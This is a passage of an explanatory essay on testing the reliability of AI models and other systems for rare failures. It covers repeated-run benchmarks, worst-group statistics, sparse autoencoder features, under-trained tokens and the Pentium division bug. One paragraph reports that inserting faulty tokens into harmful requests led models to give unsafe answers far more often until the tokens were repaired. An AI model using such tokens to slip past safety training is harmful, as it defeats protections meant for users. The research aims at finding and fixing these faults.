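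They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. A wrong answer key makes a correct answer look like a failure, which is a problem for anyone who studies a model's worst results.

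Reliability rose much less than accuracy. On the Princeton team's public leaderboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent has 16.7% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate has 80.0% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.85. About four-fifths of the difference in reliability comes from predictability. Consistency is 0.72 for the least accurate agent and 0.77 for the most accurate, and an agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.76. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

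The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. The weakest agent already scored 0.92 on robustness, which left little room for improvement. An agent that fails at nearly everything is also very consistent, which raises weak agents' scores. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective and that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also address the objection that better models will become reliable anyway, saying this is true only as accuracy approaches 100%, which is still some way off.

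A bigger problem is that a rare mechanism that fails every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Repeated runs expose the parts of a model that work intermittently, but finding the parts that never work requires another method.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by combining repeated runs with small groups of near-identical questions. The exam has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

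The strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. Kelly and colleagues estimate it from six answers to each question. If five of the six are correct, the probability that four drawn at random are all correct is 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of these probabilities for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 cuts the score from 100% to 33%.

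The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4%. Small differences on a single try became large ones on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 behind on the strict score.

Some of this drop comes from simple multiplication. The top five averaged about 97% on a single try. If tries were independent, a model with that average would get all 16 right only about 60% of the time. If each model instead always failed the same 3% of questions, scattered at random among the families, and always got the rest right, it would get about 88% of families right. The actual 86% is close to the second figure, which suggests that each of the best models mostly fails on the same few questions from one try to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra's results fit this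 pattern, with a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed.

These failures are also narrow. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined. A developer who grouped test questions by topic, or even by family, would average such a failure with similar-looking questions that the model answered correctly.

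Coarser groups still show where errors are concentrated. Visual perception caused about 73% of the wrong answers. On the strict score, Gemini 4 Carbon got 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions but 69.9% on vision. Extra reasoning helped greatly with the mathematical and rule-following questions but barely helped with vision.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the percentages do not describe everyday use. They also do not show that people are more reliable. Individual people working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the top models' single-try scores on the full exam, and they were not asked to answer every version four times.

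### How bad the worst group looks by chance

The main statistical objection to worst-group error is that some group will have the highest measured error by chance, even if the model is equally accurate on all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of 50 inputs each, and the model's true error rate is 5% in every group. The probability that a given group has nine or more errors is about 0.076%, so the probability that at least one of the 1,000 does is 1 − (1 − 0.00076)^1000, or about 53%. The worst group will therefore typically have a measured error rate of about 18%, more than three times the true rate. About 77 groups will have no errors, even though their true error rate is also 5%.

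Automatic discovery makes this worse, because an algorithm can try far more than 1,000 ways of dividing the inputs. An unconstrained algorithm could put every mistake into one group and report an error rate of 100% for that group. Sohoni and colleagues noticed a mild form of this when they allowed too many clusters. Some clusters were spurious, and the worst-group figures became unstable and too pessimistic.

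The most reliable remedy is to confirm a bad group on new data. If the group's 18% was due to chance, 50 new inputs from it will show about 5%. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) recommends this check for groups found in clinical risk models, and also recommends checking whether the pattern remains without the smallest groups. Bissoto and colleagues found their groups on one set of X-rays and measured accuracy on another. The reversed X-ray subsets from MIT have been confirmed on new models but not yet on new patients.

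Fresh data does not help if someone picks the worst of many groups on that data too. The standard protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. After Bissoto and colleagues applied it, 11 of their 15 groups still differed significantly in accuracy from the remaining patients. With many small groups, though, the correction makes real differences hard to detect. Among 1,000 groups of 50, a group would need 11 errors, or 22%, to count as significantly worse than a 5% error rate. A group with a true error rate of 15% would have that many errors only about 12% of the time. *Subgroup Discovery with the Cox Model* (2025), which searches for groups in survival data, warns that Bonferroni may be too conservative for hundreds of subgroups and uses a held-out test set as a partial solution.

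Another remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each group's error rate towards the overall rate. The pull is stronger when groups are small and when true rates seem to differ little. Suppose true error rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 2 points. Sampling 50 inputs per group adds a standard deviation of about 3 points, so roughly 70% of the variance in the observed rates is noise. Shrinkage therefore moves each observed rate about 70% of the way to the average, which lowers the estimate for the group at 18% to about 9%. This improves the estimates for most groups but worsens the estimate for a small group that really has a high error rate.

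Developers can also use larger groups. If the same 50,000 inputs form 100 groups of 500, the worst group's measured error rate will be only about 7.5% by chance. But merging groups can hide a moderate problem. Fifty inputs with a true error rate of 20% would raise the rate in a group of 500 from 5% to 6.5%, which is still below the 7.5% expected in the worst group by chance.

Five examples are enough to detect a completely broken mechanism, provided that someone has put them in the same group. If the usual error rate is 5%, the probability of getting five errors on five inputs by chance is about 3 in 10 million, and the probability of this happening in at least one of 1,000 such groups is only about 0.03%.

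### Groups that nobody samples

Finding those five examples is harder than proving that they are a problem. If a mechanism acts on one input in a million, we would need to sample about five million random inputs to collect five cases.

Automatic discovery works at a much coarser scale. The smallest cluster that Bissoto and colleagues found had 223 of the 22,281 test X-rays, or 1%. A single unusual X-ray would have gone into whichever cluster it most resembled, and its failure would have barely changed that cluster's average. The clusters also depend on the model used to describe the images. When the researchers switched from a general-purpose model to one trained on biomedical images, they found new clusters connected with lung disease.

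Testers can do much better than random sampling when they know what to look for. A tester who suspects that a model mishandles chest X-rays without drains can collect 200 of them in an afternoon, however rare they are in the test set. But this only works for failures that someone already suspects. Kelly and colleagues, for example, began their list of weaknesses with failures that users had found and posted on social media. Extrapolation can sometimes estimate the rate of a failure too rare to sample, but only after someone has decided which failure to look for.

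## The case for measuring each internal component

A developer who can see inside a model can list its components, find or write inputs that use each one, and check the output on those inputs, without having to guess which failures to look for. A rarely used component is then not much harder to test than a common one, because the developer targets it directly instead of waiting for an input that happens to use it.

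If a tester can write inputs that trigger a one-in-a-million mechanism, getting five cases of it takes only five inputs instead of five million. The amount of testing the whole model needs then depends on how many components it has and how many tests each one needs, not on how rarely the components act.

### From a list of components to a confirmed fault

1. List the components. They might be neurons, the features of a sparse autoencoder, or the entries in the model's vocabulary.
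2. Run the model on a large sample of text and record how often each component is active.
3. Gather inputs that activate each component. The sample will contain plenty for the common ones. For the rare ones, search a larger collection or write new inputs.
4. Run the model on those inputs and calculate each component's conditional error, with its uncertainty. If the model fails on 42 of 45 inputs, the conditional error is 93%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to 98%.
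5. Rank the components by conditional error, and allow for the number tested, since the worst of thousands will look bad by chance.
6. Confirm the worst cases by ablation.

The last step depends on the kind of fault. If a component interferes with the rest of the model, removing it should stop the errors. Removal won't fix errors that occur because the component never learned its job, so the tester has to replace it with something that does the job and see whether the errors stop.

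Measuring conditional error also requires a standard of correctness. In small networks trained on artificial data, researchers know what each feature's output should be and can measure its error exactly. Nobody knows the correct output for every feature in a language model, so a tester usually has to use the model's overall error while a feature is active. Vocabulary entries are an exception because the full list is known, an input that uses an entry is usually easy to write, and the model should at least be able to repeat the entry.

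### Under-trained tokens

Most language models split text into tokens by byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Developers do this before training the model, often on different text. A string that is common in the vocabulary sample but rare in the training text gets its own token, which then rarely appears in training.

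Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up when it reads the token. Training adjusts these numbers whenever the token occurs. If the token almost never occurs, its embedding remains nearly meaningless, and the model may misread the token or produce garbled text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. Such tokens barely affect the average loss because they almost never appear in ordinary text.

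Land and Bartolo (2024) showed in *Fishing for Magikarp* how to find these tokens from their embeddings. Many developers train with weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step. Training updates counteract this shrinkage for common tokens but not for unused ones, whose embeddings shrink towards zero. A very short embedding therefore suggests that its token was unused in training.

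This works for models that keep separate embeddings for reading and writing tokens. Some models use the same embeddings for both. In those models, training pushes every token that is never the right answer in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused to get a reference direction u, and scored each token's embedding e by its cosine distance from u:

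C = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

A score near zero means that the token points the same way as the unused ones.

They then tested the 2% of each vocabulary whose embeddings looked most suspicious, using prompts designed to make the model repeat the token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. To check how many under-trained tokens this selection missed, they also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo, a model with public training data. The full test confirmed 191 under-trained tokens, and testing only the most suspicious 2% would have found 175 of them, or about 92%.

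| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained. Apart from vocabulary size, the main cause was a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same text for both, had only 10 under-trained tokens. GPT-J, which used GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, had 200. For Qwen1.5, 83% of the tested tokens failed, so there were probably many more under-trained tokens beyond the 2% cut-off.

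A token's embedding is an imperfect guide to how a model will handle that token. Land and Bartolo describe the relationship as noisy, and their strict threshold misses some tokens that still cause trouble. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used the embeddings of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss to look for faulty tokens in GPT-5, which has the same vocabulary but secret parameters. When asked to repeat one of these tokens, GPT-5 replied with an unrelated word in Malayalam. A reader objected that many influences affect an embedding's length and that only ablations could settle what it means.

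### Testing and repairing the whole vocabulary

Later researchers have relied less on embeddings. *GlitchMiner* (2024) searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what comes next, because methods with predefined patterns adapt poorly to new kinds of model. In *GlitchPatch* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry of ten models by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. On average, the models failed at least one task for 14.9% of their vocabulary.

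This is far more than Land and Bartolo's 1%, mostly because the standard is different. Many models are bad at counting letters, even in familiar words, but the share is still about 8% if we count only failures to repeat a token. Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat 11,733 tokens, against 556 confirmed cases in its close relative Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues required an exact copy on a single attempt, which is much easier to fail than a 1% probability threshold. They also included tokens that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo left out. They used one prompt per task, so their test doesn't measure how often a model would fail on a token if the prompt were worded differently.

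Most of the failures carried over to more practical tasks. For 2,000 faulty tokens in each of five models, Tang and colleagues had the model answer a question about something with the token in its name, copy text containing the token, and complete code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens.

Replacing a faulty token with healthy ones tests whether that token caused the failure. One model, for example, read "fortawesome" as a single faulty token and took it for a fort-building game. When a space was added in the middle, the model read ordinary tokens instead and correctly described a library of icons. Tang and colleagues searched for a sequence of healthy tokens that spells exactly the same text as each faulty one, and gave the model that sequence instead. They didn't change the model's parameters, and 85.1% of the faulty tokens then passed all three tests.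 This is good evidence that the original tokens caused the failures.

A cruder repair, deleting the rules that build the faulty tokens, increased the total number of faults in Qwen3.8-27B. It fixed 41% of the faulty tokens but broke 6.5% of the healthy ones, because some healthy tokens are built from faulty ones. For example, the faulty token "rastructure" is a step in building the healthy token "Infrastructure".

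The successful repair fixed thousands of tokens in every model, yet the average score on four standard benchmarks changed by at most 0.025 percentage points. This suggests that the faults hardly matter in ordinary use, but an attacker can insert a faulty token on purpose. When Tang and colleagues put such tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time, and the repair cut this to 6.1%.

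Some strange replies have causes other than a faulty token. Tang and colleagues mention a case from Claude Opus 5, but the post they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a prompt that breaks off after "see the below". The poster thinks the model filled in the missing text.

### Writing text that activates a feature

Inputs for the features of a sparse autoencoder are harder to write because the tester has a direction in the model's activations but doesn't know what text would produce it. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the open model Qwen3.6-27B to write that text. They gave the copy a direction and rewarded it for writing text that made the original model's activations point the same way. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model.

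The study used a tool to write eight texts for each of 1,998 features, with the aim of activating the feature. A feature counted as a failure if none of its eight texts pushed it above its activation threshold, and 11.6% of the features failed. A failure means only that the tool could not write text that activates the feature. The study does not show that anything is wrong with the features or with how the model uses them.

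The tool failed far more often on rare features, which most need it, than on common ones. It activated only 42% of the rarest tenth of features and 74% of the next tenth. Its success rate in the other eight tenths ranged from 91% to 98%, with no clear trend.

The features that failed were still active often enough for a tester to collect real examples. They were active a median of 2,760 times in a sample of 60.8 million tokens, or about once in 22,000 tokens. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave another language model 16 such examples, it wrote text that activated 84.5% of features in the rarest of four groups, compared with the tool's 62.4%. They excluded features that were never active in the sample, so they did not measure a success rate for features too rare to appear in it.

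The failure rate also depends on the type of feature. The tool failed on 1.6% of features that track a topic, but on 40% of those that track numbers in a certain format and 57% of those that depend on the position of blank space. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that a direction does not contain enough information about the surrounding structure, such as the table that a number appears in. Extra training on the failed features made the tool worse. After one attempt, it worked on 26 of them but no longer worked on 304 other features.

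Even when the tool succeeds, the texts it generates may be too similar to one another to give a fair estimate of conditional error. Feature descriptions based on these texts matched only 38% of the real passages in which the feature was active, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real passages. A tester who used only the generated texts could miss a fault that shows up in other text.

### Features that miss cases and features that are missing

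A feature can also seem to track a concept while missing particular cases of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) calls this problem "feature absorption". One feature in the study seemed to respond to words that start with S but stayed inactive on "short".

Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for using few features at once. It could represent "short" with two features, one for the word and a general one for starting with S. But it can get the same result with one feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the feature for "short" and leaving the general feature off. A tester who collects inputs where the general feature is active will then never see "short", so if the model mishandles that word's first letter, the general feature's conditional error will not include the mistake.

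Other concepts, especially rare ones, have no feature, and a single dictionary that covered them would be enormous. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, trained smaller, specialised dictionaries instead. They used a little text from a chosen field to retrieve similar passages from a large collection, then continued training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on those passages. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of text to find 13.9 million more. The specialised dictionary covered more of the rare words in physics papers than one given the same extra training on general text.

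They also changed the training loss to put more weight on the worst cases. For N examples with losses L₁ to L_N, the tilted loss is

(1/t) × ln[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

The tilted loss is close to the average loss when t is near zero and close to the largest loss when t is large. For example, if 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, the average is 1.009, but the tilted loss is 3.2 for t = 1 and 9.3 for t = 10. In a small experiment with a very large t, the largest error fell and the average error rose slightly.

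Muhamed and colleagues then tested whether a specialised dictionary helps repair a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it mostly learned to detect gender. When tested on men and women in both jobs, its accuracy was 24.4% on the worst of the four groups. Removing gender-related features raised worst-group accuracy to 76.0% with the ordinary dictionary and 88.5% with the specialised one.

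After the researchers retrained the classifier, however, the scores were 89.0% and 89.5%, so the specialised dictionary's advantage almost disappeared. They had also used examples from all four groups to choose which features to remove. And someone has to pick the field in advance, so they still have to guess where the failures are.

### Neuron coverage

Researchers tried to test networks part by part well before sparse autoencoders became common. *DeepXplore* (2017) is an early work on neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers measure how many lines of a program their tests run. A bug in a line that no test runs will stay hidden, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still uses this analogy to argue for coverage. Ordinary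 code coverage is of little use for a neural network because nearly every input runs the same lines of code.

Neuron coverage turned out to be a poor guide to faults. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), 25 random inputs can reach almost 100% coverage, and testers can still find unusual failures after coverage is complete. Coverage does vary with the network and the threshold. In the DeepXplore experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports only a weak link between coverage and how well a network resists misleading inputs.

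Researchers also developed stricter measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines one that divides the range of values each neuron produced in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. This still measures only whether a test reached part of the network, not whether the output was right.

Defenders of component testing can reply that coverage stops at the third step of the procedure, gathering inputs for each component but never calculating a conditional error. A neuron can also have several unrelated functions, so a single test of it may check only one of them.

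The tests reached full coverage quickly, which also suggests that those neurons were active very often. Twenty-five random inputs have a 93% chance of activating a component that is active on a tenth of inputs. The chance falls to 41% for a component active on 2.1% of inputs, the average in Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model, and to 0.0025% for one active on a millionth of inputs. The disappointing results are therefore weak evidence about testing rarely active components.

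### The GPT-2 small audit

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran a version of the procedure on GPT-2 small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". It completed 239 of 300 sentences correctly. For each of 24,576 sparse autoencoder features, the researchers compared the average activation on failures with the average on successes. They found significant differences in 146 features after correcting for the number of tests.

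The feature most strongly associated with failure was automatically labeled "cryptographic keys". It was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes, and it responded almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, but on only 19 of the other 255. Those 45 prompts made up 15% of the test and contributed 14 percentage points of the 20.3% error rate.

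Further tests gave no evidence that this feature caused the failures by leading the model to confuse door keys with encryption keys. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature, the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two. Across five runs with different random seeds, which changed the prompts but not the autoencoder, the feature ranked first only in the original run. A simple classifier also predicted failures just as well from the model's raw activations as from the top 100 features.

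The change in ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top ten features had almost equal scores in the original run and a slightly different set of prompts could easily have changed their order. The ablation is stronger evidence against the simple explanation, but it covered only one feature in one layer. The cause could lie in an earlier layer or in several features together.

Defenders can say the procedure worked. The conditional error revealed a weakness, with failure rates of 75% to 93% on the keys prompts in all five runs. The ablation then kept the researchers from attributing the failures to the wrong component. Nobody had designed the test to find this weakness, because earlier researchers had treated the eight possible objects as interchangeable.

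A critic can answer that sorting the results by object would have revealed the same weakness without looking inside the model. A fault that affects one prompt in seven is also not rare. The other 255 prompts included only 19 failures, and just five features were still significantly associated with failure on those prompts.

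## The case from reliability engineering

Engineers of processors, aircraft and software have long dealt with faults far rarer than GPT-2 small's trouble with "the keys". Their discipline, reliability engineering, studies how often systems fail and how to make failures rarer or less harmful. Its methods start from a system's parts and the ways each part can fail, so it is an obvious model for anyone who distrusts a neural network's average score. One of its most famous cases is a bug in Intel's Pentium processor, which went on sale in 1993.

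### Five wrong entries in a table

In October 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, noticed that his Pentium computer sometimes divided incorrectly. Three Pentiums got 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441 wrong, while his older computers got it right. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) traces the mistake to a single table and reconstructs its contents by examining the chip under a microscope.

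The Pentium divides much as people do on paper, working out one digit of the answer at a time. At each step it has a remainder p and a divisor d. It chooses a digit q, subtracts q times d from the remainder, and multiplies the result by 4 because it works in base 4:

new p = 4 × (p − q × d)

The digit q can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits let the chip correct for an earlier digit that was slightly too large, so it can choose q from rough values of p and d. It looks q up in a table of 2,048 entries, using the first seven binary digits of p and four binary digits of d.

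The chip can correct itself only while p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If q is within 2/3 of p/d, the next ratio is at most 4 × 2/3 = 8/3 in size, so it stays in range. Suppose p/d is 2.6. The right digit is 2, which makes the next ratio 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. If the table gives 0 instead, the next ratio is 10.4, and no later digit can make up the difference. Five entries in the Pentium's table were 0 when they should have been 2.

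The designers had put zeros in the parts of the table they expected the chip never to use, and the five entries lay at the edge of such a region. Accounts differ on how they ended up there. Intel blamed a faulty script that copied the table into the chip. *The Pentium Problem* quotes that explanation alongside a rival claim that someone had wrongly proved the entries would never be needed. Shirriff, who found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, doubts Intel's version. The edge of the region is exactly where it would be if someone had wrongly moved one boundary line down by 1/8, which looks more like a mathematical mistake than a copying error.

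Intel estimated that one random division in about nine billion gives a wrong result. Errors are this rare, even though the five entries make up 0.24% of the table and a division can take 34 steps, because the chip reaches those entries only after an unlucky run of carries over several steps. Such a run requires a divisor that begins with one of five binary patterns followed by a long string of ones.

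The same pairs of numbers trigger the bug every time. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (1994), suggests dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the answer by 3,145,727. A faulty Pentium returns 4,195,579 instead of 4,195,835. The five entries had a combined activation frequency of about one in nine billion random divisions and a conditional error of practically 100%.

### Once in 27,000 years or once in 24 days

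Intel said that the flaw in its Pentium chip would give an average spreadsheet user a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) estimated once every 24 days, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of divisions that go wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Time between errors for one user | 27,000 years | 24 days |

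The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000. The share of divisions that go wrong accounts for a factor of 90, and the number of divisions for a factor of 4,200. (Nine billion divisions at 1,000 a day would actually take about 25,000 years, so Intel must have rounded somewhere.)

The factor of 90 comes from the companies' different assumptions about inputs. Intel treated every pattern of binary digits as equally likely. IBM Research pointed out that everyday arithmetic produces the dangerous patterns much more often than that. For example, a computer stores 4.1 and 1.1 only approximately, so 4.1 − 1.1 can come out just below 3, and in binary such a number contains a long run of ones. When IBM Research added and subtracted ten random amounts such as $4.57, about one result in 300 was a risky divisor. For its final estimate, it assumed that one divisor in 1,000 was risky and that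 one numerator in 100,000 would trigger an error with such a divisor.

Gwennap considered IBM's error rate an extreme upper bound, partly because it ignored how often people divide by whole numbers, which cannot trigger the bug directly. IBM's count of divisions was a worse estimate, because it assumed 15 minutes a day of continuous recalculation. Recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, and a division that was right the first time will be right again. IBM also sold a competing processor. Yet Gwennap did not think the bug was harmless for everyone, since an engineer whose programs did 100 million divisions a day could expect an error about every three months.

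In Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Pratt called the bug's error rate "extraordinarily dependent on the application". Pratt (1995) measured the rate for different inputs in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*. Random numbers at ordinary precision produced one wrong division in 40 billion. A simulation that started from the number 1 and repeatedly added, subtracted, multiplied and divided the results produced one in 4 million. When Pratt subtracted a millionth from each whole number up to 100 and divided the results by one another, about one division in 400 was off by at least one part in a million. The same five entries thus produced error rates that differed by a factor of 100 million.

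Errors also spread. In Pratt's simulation, 12 faulty divisions had few consequences for a long time, but then their wrong results began to feed into one another and produced about 1,700 further errors.

Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel and notes that Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the bug in actual use. This is weaker evidence for Intel's view than it sounds, because the chip gave no sign of an error and few people check their computer's division on another machine. An error that is rare for each user can also be frequent across all users. Gwennap estimated that Intel had shipped 4 to 5 million faulty chips. If each did 1,000 random divisions a day, as Intel assumed, someone would get a wrong answer about every two days.

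Intel eventually offered everyone a replacement, at a cost of $475 million. Shirriff regards this as a huge expense for minimal gain, and a defender of average error as a metric would agree. Part of the public's objection was that anyone could reproduce the error at home.

### Proving one step at a time

Pratt's lesson for testing is that engineers often try to test every reachable part of a system but will write no tests for a part they wrongly believe is unreachable. Random tests have a better chance of reaching it, though in this case they would need billions of attempts. Testers of neural networks could make the same mistake with the dead features in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, because some of those features may just be rare.

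A proof covers the cases that nobody thought to test. Proving a whole divider correct was out of reach in the 1990s, because the standard method represented a circuit's output as a graph of yes-or-no decisions, and for division this graph grows exponentially with the length of the numbers. Bryant (1996), in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit*, checked a single step instead, using two conditions:

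1. If p/d is between −8/3 and 8/3 before the step, it must still be in that range afterwards.
2. The new remainder must equal 4 × (p − q × d).

If these conditions hold for every possible p and d, each step leaves a remainder that the next step can handle, so no division can go out of range. The check took about ten minutes on a workstation and failed when Bryant changed the five entries from 2 to 0. The same method could also generate a correct table from the conditions. The check shows that Intel could have caught the bug this way, but Bryant ran it on an outside engineer's reconstruction of the divider, not on Intel's actual circuit.

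Edelman (1996) warns against concluding from the bug that dividers of this kind are too complicated to test, and mentions a tester that concentrates on the boundaries between regions of the table. Intel's repair removed the most dangerous boundary by putting a 2 in every unused entry, so that none could be blank by mistake. This also simplified the table, and the new circuit needed about a third fewer rows.

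Intel has focused on proving its arithmetic circuits correct ever since, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (Bentley, 2001) describes the company's first large-scale use of such proofs. The team maintained over 10,000 proofs and reran them as the design changed. They found just over 100 bugs this way, in a project that recorded nearly 8,000 before making the first chip. Bentley thinks no other check before manufacture would have found about 20 of the bugs found by proof. One of those 20 was a multiplication bug that random inputs would trigger about once in 5 × 10²⁰ attempts, making it more than 50 billion times as rare as the division bug.

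Testing remained important, and Bentley's team found large gaps in it. They had written more than 12,000 tests to explore everything the chip's instructions could do, but measured that these tests used less than 10% of the paths through the chip's built-in low-level programs. The team had avoided certain memory faults because simulating them was slow. After adding these faults to the tests, they found several bugs. Measuring coverage was useful here because it showed the team which parts they had never tested, although neuron coverage has a poor record as a measure of quality.

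By the time of the Core i7, Intel used proofs instead of most tests to check the part of the processor that carries out calculations. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009) that this took about 20 person-years for over 2,700 basic operations. A single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, so exhaustive testing was impossible.

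Three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, fewer than in any other major part of the design. In one case, the team had not finished the relevant proof. In another, the specification left out an important condition. In the third, the circuit followed an agreed protocol that was itself wrong. A proof can show only that a part meets its specification, and two of the three bugs were in what the engineers had specified.

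### Five-thousand-year faults

Many of the faults in large programs are very rare. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM analysed the faults that customers had met in several of the company's software products, treating each fault as having its own failure rate. About a third of the faults were so rare that a single customer would meet a given one only about once in 5,000 years of use, while a small number of frequent faults caused most of the problems.

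A defender of averages could cite Adams's practical advice. Customers gain most from early fixes for the few frequent faults. For faults that appear only after long use, a typical customer is better off waiting until one causes a problem, because installing fixes takes time and each fix can introduce new faults.

The advice concerns a typical customer, though, and the calculation is different for a supplier. If 10,000 customers use a program, a 5,000-year fault causes about two failures a year. If the program has 1,000 such faults, each customer can expect a failure from one of them about every five years. Removing any one fault would barely change this figure.

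*Software reliability* reports an experiment that directly measured the failure rates of individual errors by running programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs. These rates varied so widely that many popular models of software reliability could not be right. Each correction reduced a program's failure rate by a roughly constant factor, so testers have to wait longer and longer to find the next error.

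### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a life-critical system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

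Engineers had hoped to avoid this by recording how the failure rate fell as they removed bugs and extrapolating to the rate after the last repair. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive bugs. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target for a flight system that handles ten inputs a second. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

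Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by asking how much confidence a clean record should give. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another S hours is

T / (T + S)

If S equals T, this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. For the chance of failure in the next hour to be one in a billion, the observer needs about a billion hours without a failure, or 114,000 years. An observer who already had good reason to think the system extremely reliable would need fewer, but that reason would have to come from something other than testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that anyone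 can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

This argument can be made without knowing how a system works, so it applies to neural networks as they are. However, Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive flight system, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a language model. They also calculated that systems are easier to test if they receive inputs less often. If a system receives one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers need only 16 days to reach their target. A chatbot that answers a billion messages a day is much harder to test. Someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than running the program. When a language model answers open-ended questions, this may be the most expensive part of the test.

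### Latent faults and dormant parts

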